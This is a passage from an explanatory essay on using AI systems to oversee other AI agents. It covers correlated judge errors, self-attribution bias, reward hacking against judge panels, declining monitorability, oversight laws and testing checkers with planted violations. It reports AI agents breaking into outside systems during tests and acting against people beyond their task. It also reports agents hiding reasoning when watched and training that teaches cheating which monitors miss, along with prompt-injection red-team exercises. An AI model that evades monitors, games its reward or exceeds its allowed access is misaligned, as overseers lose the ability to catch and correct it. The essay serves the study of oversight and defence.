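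Permission checks could produce more or less overlap. Most of the out-of-scope actions the three coding-agent checkers approved crossed limits the user hadn't stated. Any model given the same incomplete request could make the same mistake, even if it was trained very differently. If the user states the limits, fewer mistakes remain, and there is no good reason to assume their correlation would also be 0.391.

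### When more judges help

The best single judge in Kohli's first test was right about as often as the panel, but Kohli could identify that judge only because the right answers were known. The average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the panel's majority vote. A panel is therefore useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, though a small test with known answers might be a cheaper way to identify that model.

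In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel of AI judges outperformed every one of its members. Seven models, each with three prompts, checked product labels against descriptions, for example whether the text showed that a laptop stand was silver. The average correlation between these 21 judges was 0.36, which made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Yet an expert who reviewed 100 of their unanimous decisions overturned none.

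That is far below the 9.1 percent in Kohli's test, even though the numbers of effective votes are similar. The task was easier, and the expert saw only cases in which the panel also agreed with the program that had generated the label. With only 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Even so, the result shows that a panel worth few effective votes can be reliable when its members are accurate and the question is clear.

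Variety helped somewhat in the product test. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges. The changes raised their measure of variety by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The added judges ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy, and the removed ones ranked in the top six. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

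*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

If any member of a safety panel can block an action, one objection is enough to stop it, but the panel raises more false alarms. The panel's miss rate is then the share of dangerous actions that every member misses. The average correlation between pairs of members doesn't determine that share. Suppose three members each miss 10 of 100 dangerous actions, and each pair shares two misses. If all three miss the same two actions, those two get past the panel. If each pair shares a different two, the panel catches all 100.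 Each member's miss rate and the correlation between each pair are the same in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models failed on the same questions. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), although the correlations between pairs of models implied that this would happen on only a little over 2 percent. Some of the 17 may have had a wrong answer key, or correct answers that the grading program didn't recognise. Every model failed on the same 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions when the models had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests hide some of this overlap, because with enough models at least one is likely to guess correctly. Chen also found that varied groups of models did better than groups of similar models when the models were of comparable quality, but that combining models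 rarely beat the best single model.

### When the overseer resembles the agent

A single overseer can also share mistakes with the agent it checks. An agent that deletes a useful file by mistake probably judged the file to be useless, and an overseer that makes the same mistake will approve the deletion. If the agent and the overseer are each wrong about 10 percent of actions and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the overseer misses 45 percent of the agent's mistakes. Testing the overseer on dangerous commands written by people wouldn't reveal this, because those commands aren't drawn from the cases the agent got wrong.

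The same problem appears when one model grades another without an answer key, because the judge tends to accept any answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong when they had answered incorrectly themselves.

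Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade written answers from 39 models. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 percent right while the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They couldn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

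Similarity is greatest when a model checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code and other actions either in a new conversation or in the one where they had just produced them. In one test of code repairs, the chance that a working repair got a higher rating than a broken one fell from 99 percent in a new conversation to 89 percent in the original one. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file when they rated it in the original conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

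Developers can avoid much of this bias by having the model judge the action in a separate conversation. But they could easily miss the need for one, because the bias was much weaker when models rated examples from other models or people. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of such examples will overestimate how well it checks itself. A separate conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's training.

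Shared mistakes are more dangerous when an agent searches for whatever its overseers will approve. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. Averaging reduces the errors that judges don't share, but leaves the shared ones. The more answers the system generates, the more the panel's errors inflate the winning score. If all the answers are equally good and the errors in the panel's average score follow a normal distribution, the best-scoring of 10 answers will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2.

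The judges' scores can't reveal a shared mistake of this kind. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Detecting the difference requires an outside check, such as running the code to see whether it works. But random errors in the outside check look like errors that the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside checks of different kinds, such as an exact test and a judge that isn't on the panel.

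## What the evidence implies for handing AI oversight to AI

Companies already use AI to oversee AI. Typically, one agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Companies still have to decide how far to rely on such monitors and which decisions to leave to people.

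### The case for delegation

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to oversee very capable AI. They see no fundamental reason why AI should stop improving at human level. Overseeing a system gets harder as its abilities outgrow the overseer's, especially if it works at the scale and speed of a machine. Their approach therefore uses AI as well as people to oversee such systems. They also expect monitoring to improve as AI does.

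AI oversight already involves too much work for people to do. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for similar cases (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, 77 people would have needed a year of full-time work to review them, and many transcripts take much longer than a minute to read.

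A machine's attention also declines less than a person's over a long session, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed. A developer who finds a fault in an AI overseer can fix every copy at once, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of human reviewers.

Keeping a person in charge of every command is therefore less cautious than it sounds. AI oversight should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the job, and those testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. In a search of 481 million transcripts, hardly any would be reviewed without AI.

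### The case for caution

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

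As models become more capable, an AI overseer that was good enough may stop being so. Missing one harmful action in ten may be acceptable while the worst an agent can do is delete a database. The same miss rate could be unacceptable a year later if agents can do more harm by then.

AISI's concern is instead monitorability, its term for how well others can tell what an AI system is doing and catch it when it does something wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

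OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The prediction is based on two indirect measures that the paper calls imperfect. But OpenAI relies partly on reading its models' reasoning to argue that they are safe, so it had little to gain from this prediction.

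None of this shows that people would do better. Someone who reads an agent's log sees the same actions and reasoning as an AI monitor, and if the reasoning leaves out something important, both can miss it. Weakening monitorability is therefore a reason not to rely on monitoring alone, whether by people or AI. Shah and colleagues suggest treating an AI system like a potentially untrustworthy employee and restricting its access. For example, an agent without the password to the customer database can't delete it, even if every monitor fails.

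### Laws that require a human overseer

Many governments have responded to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can then blame that official if something goes wrong.

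Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works before the public reviews the plan. The experiments on automation bias and permission prompts support the first half of Green's argument. Measuring how often human oversight protects a flawed system from criticism is harder. A legal requirement for human oversight can also help even if the overseer misses most errors, because it gives someone the authority to stop the system and gives the people affected someone to complain to.

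Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

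These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after those dates, Article 14 wouldn't normally require a person to approve an ordinary coding agent's commands, because such an agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

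Article 14 is better than only requiring a human signature, because it names automation bias and calls for effective oversight. But it doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require anyone to measure how much overseers miss. A company might try to comply by warning its staff about automation bias. In Skitka's flight experiments, explaining the two kinds of error made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the machine didn't flag.

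### Where the comparison with other enforcers breaks down

An interlock enforces a written limit, such as a maximum pressure, and a technician can check whether it did so. An AI overseer often has to work out what the user would have wanted, and permission checkers approved many actions that crossed unstated limits. In this respect, an AI overseer is much more like a content moderator than a shutdown valve, so we should not expect it to match a valve's low miss rate.

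Developers can make some of an AI checker's work more like an interlock's, though. Anthropic now has a rule that its permission checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The checker still has to recognise the action, but it no longer has to decide whether the user would object.

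Overseers of AI also have to deal with more capable adaptation than traffic enforcers do. New York drivers covered their number plates, and Toronto drivers sped up once the cameras had gone. AI systems could respond to monitoring in similar ways, and early signs suggest that some do. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. It also reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

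Training can produce this adaptation even if the model doesn't plan it. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 training runs, and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the developer penalises those 90, the other 10 still earn a full reward, so training strengthens whatever made them hard to catch. After many rounds, the monitor may find no cheating, either because the agent has stopped or because it now cheats only in ways the monitor misses. Shah and colleagues therefore warn that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches.

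A driver who finds a gap between two cameras can tell a few friends, but a habit a model learns in training is in every copy of it. On the other hand, a developer can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and compare what it does, which no city can do with a driver.

Shah and colleagues distinguish between mistakes, in which an AI system doesn't know that it is causing harm, and misalignment, in which it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Experience from hospitals and chemical plants is therefore a fairly good guide to AI mistakes. It is a worse guide to misalignment, because chemical plant equipment doesn't try to get around its safety controls, as a misaligned AI might.

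The overseer and the agent may also have learned from the same data, or even be the same model, whereas a speed camera has no such link to a driver. A panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes, so adding more similar overseers may not help much.

Finally, developers replace their models every few months. By contrast, the Norwegian records of failed valves and smoke detectors are useful because the same kinds of device stay in service for years. If one agent action in 1,000 is a violation, a company would have to examine 300,000 actions to see how its checker handled 300 violations, and by then it might have changed both the checker and the agent. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems.

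The findings about people apply to AI oversight much better than the findings about automated enforcers do. A programmer who answers a hundred permission prompts has the same kind of attention as a nurse who hears a hundred alarms. We therefore know more about how people are likely to fail at overseeing AI than about how AI overseers are likely to fail.

### Testing with planted violations

A company can find out much faster how often an overseer misses violations if it tests the overseer instead of waiting for real violations. It mixes known violations in with ordinary actions, makes sure none of them can run, and counts how many the overseer catches. Industrial plants similarly test shutdown valves before an emergency happens.

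A checker that misses 1 percent of such violations has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of catching 300 in a row. If a checker does catch all 300, the test therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, an upper limit of about 1 percent on its miss rate. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent limit after n trials without a miss is 3/n.

| Planted violations, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
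|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the checker misses even one, it takes about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a limit of 1 percent.

The first row of the table applies to Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as bad. That is reassuring, but a search that misses almost half of such incidents would still have about a 7 percent chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search works well.

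The number of trials can be misleading too. A testing firm, Trajectory Labs, hid instructions in places such as web pages to try to trick Claude models running in auto mode into harmful actions. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent, but they were 72 attacks repeated ten times each. If a model that resists an attack once nearly always resists it again, there were in effect only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4 percent. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the checker.

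Most importantly, the limit applies only to violations like the planted ones. A checker could catch 300 commands that delete databases and still approve the deletion of a colleague's old files. If 300 planted violations are split evenly among six kinds, each kind gets 50 trials, and a perfect score supports an upper limit of only about 6 percent on the miss rate for each. The test gives no limit for a seventh kind that nobody thought to include.

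A developer also shouldn't write all of its own tests, because it may overlook the same dangers in the tests that it overlooked when building the checker. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team, the people who try to defeat a safeguard, from the people who build it. They would also give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguard, because real attackers may put in more effort.

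Anthropic did something like this with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked and kept another set secret, to test whether the checker had learned to recognise more than the examples Anthropic had seen. The improved checker caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that 7 percent isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

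Planted tests cost money because someone has to keep writing new ones. They also have to look real, because if an agent or overseer can tell a test from ordinary work, a good score may show only that it behaves well in tests. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

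Testing human reviewers with planted violations is harder than testing an automated checker. Every copy of the checker has the same weaknesses, so one set of 300 trials covers them all, but 300 trials split among 100 reviewers give each person only three. Planting violations also makes them more common, so the test will underestimate how often reviewers miss violations on ordinary days unless the company keeps planting them all year.

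### What other safeguards cost

The English motorway cameras began applying wrong speed limits after an upgrade, and nobody noticed for years. A company should therefore repeat its planted tests after every change to the checker, the agent or the agent's tools. Changes outside the checker matter because an update to another system can break a rule that nobody touched, as with the amiodarone reminder. Repeating the tests delays updates, which can be dangerous when an update repairs a security hole. To reduce the delay, the company can run the new checker silently beside the old one and have people examine only the actions on which the two checkers disagree. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

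A second check is most useful when it has little in common with the first, unlike the gauge and the switch at Buncefield, which shared a contractor. For an AI overseer, the second check might be a fixed limit on what the agent can access, or an outside organisation with its own staff and methods. An outside check can help even before it starts. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

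Outside checks are limited by what reviewers can see and publish, though. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing. METR saw more when it later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

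Hospitals and the Washington Metro show why a company should limit how many alerts each reviewer gets. Suppose agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day and a checker sends 0.4 percent of them to people, producing 400 false alarms. If a reviewer can properly examine 40 a day, the company needs ten reviewers. With only five, it can send fewer actions to people and accept more misses, or it can let the reviewers rush. A limit forces the company to make this choice openly. Nobody knows the right limit for AI agents, and the hospital evidence that more alerts cause more wrong overrides is mostly correlational.

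New York's auditors found mistakes by rechecking rejected camera events, and people should likewise audit a random sample of the actions an AI checker approved. But random audits measure a miss rate poorly when violations are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a violation and auditors examine 3,000 approved actions. Even if the checker approved everything, the auditors would expect to find only three violations and would have a 5 percent chance of finding none. Audits are more useful for finding kinds of violation that nobody had thought to plant, which the company can then add to its tests.

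Auditors can also use known cases to check an automatic monitor. AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat on its tests and tried it on cases of cheating that people had found. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums, which is sensible because those cases may have been the easiest to notice.

An appeal can expose a fault that affects many other cases, as a single driver's challenge did with the motorway cameras. A user whose agent is wrongly blocked from finishing a job has a reason to appeal. But a colleague whose files the agent deleted may not know that an agent was involved, so a company should also let people outside the conversation report harm, which means paying someone to read the reports. Letting the agent argue its own case would be risky because it might talk the checker into approving something. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checker for this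 reason.

If the checker fails, the agent should stop automatically, as a fail-safe valve closes when it loses power. Claude Code already does this when the checker returns no result. But after repeated blocks, it returns to manual approval, which may replace a fairly good overseer with a much worse one. For dangerous work, it would be safer to leave the agent stopped until someone has time to investigate.

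A checker that approves everything gives no sign of failure, so a company could send it one obviously forbidden action every hour and stop all the agents if the checker approves it. A complete failure would then go unnoticed for at most an hour, although a subtler fault could last much longer. This rule would also cause some needless stops, and stopping isn't always safe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

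People can also order a halt. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening the agents' internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI lost weeks of testing. An automatic system could have stopped the agents sooner, but it couldn't have decided what to change before restarting them.

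### Which decisions suit people

People are better suited to decisions that are few, important and unhurried. In a day of coding, a person might choose the agent's task, state what it must not touch, approve its plan and review a change to a live system. An AI checker can check the hundreds of commands in between. Claude Code's users already behave roughly this way, since they reject plans far more often than individual commands.

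People should also make the decisions about the overseers themselves: how many misses are acceptable, what the agents may do, and when it is safe to restart after a halt. These decisions are rare and depend on whose interests matter as well as on facts. Machines are better suited to checks that someone can state clearly and that must run thousands of times a day, such as whether a file is leaving the company's network.

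The evidence that people do well at important decisions is weaker than the evidence that they do badly at trivial ones. Nobody seems to have planted dangerous plans among ordinary ones and counted how many people noticed. Even the professional analysts who took their time over a statistical problem mostly went along with the AI agent. A reviewer could guard against this by writing down what the agent should do before reading its proposal, just as a second nurse should work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. This takes extra time, so a company could do it for three decisions a day but not for 300.
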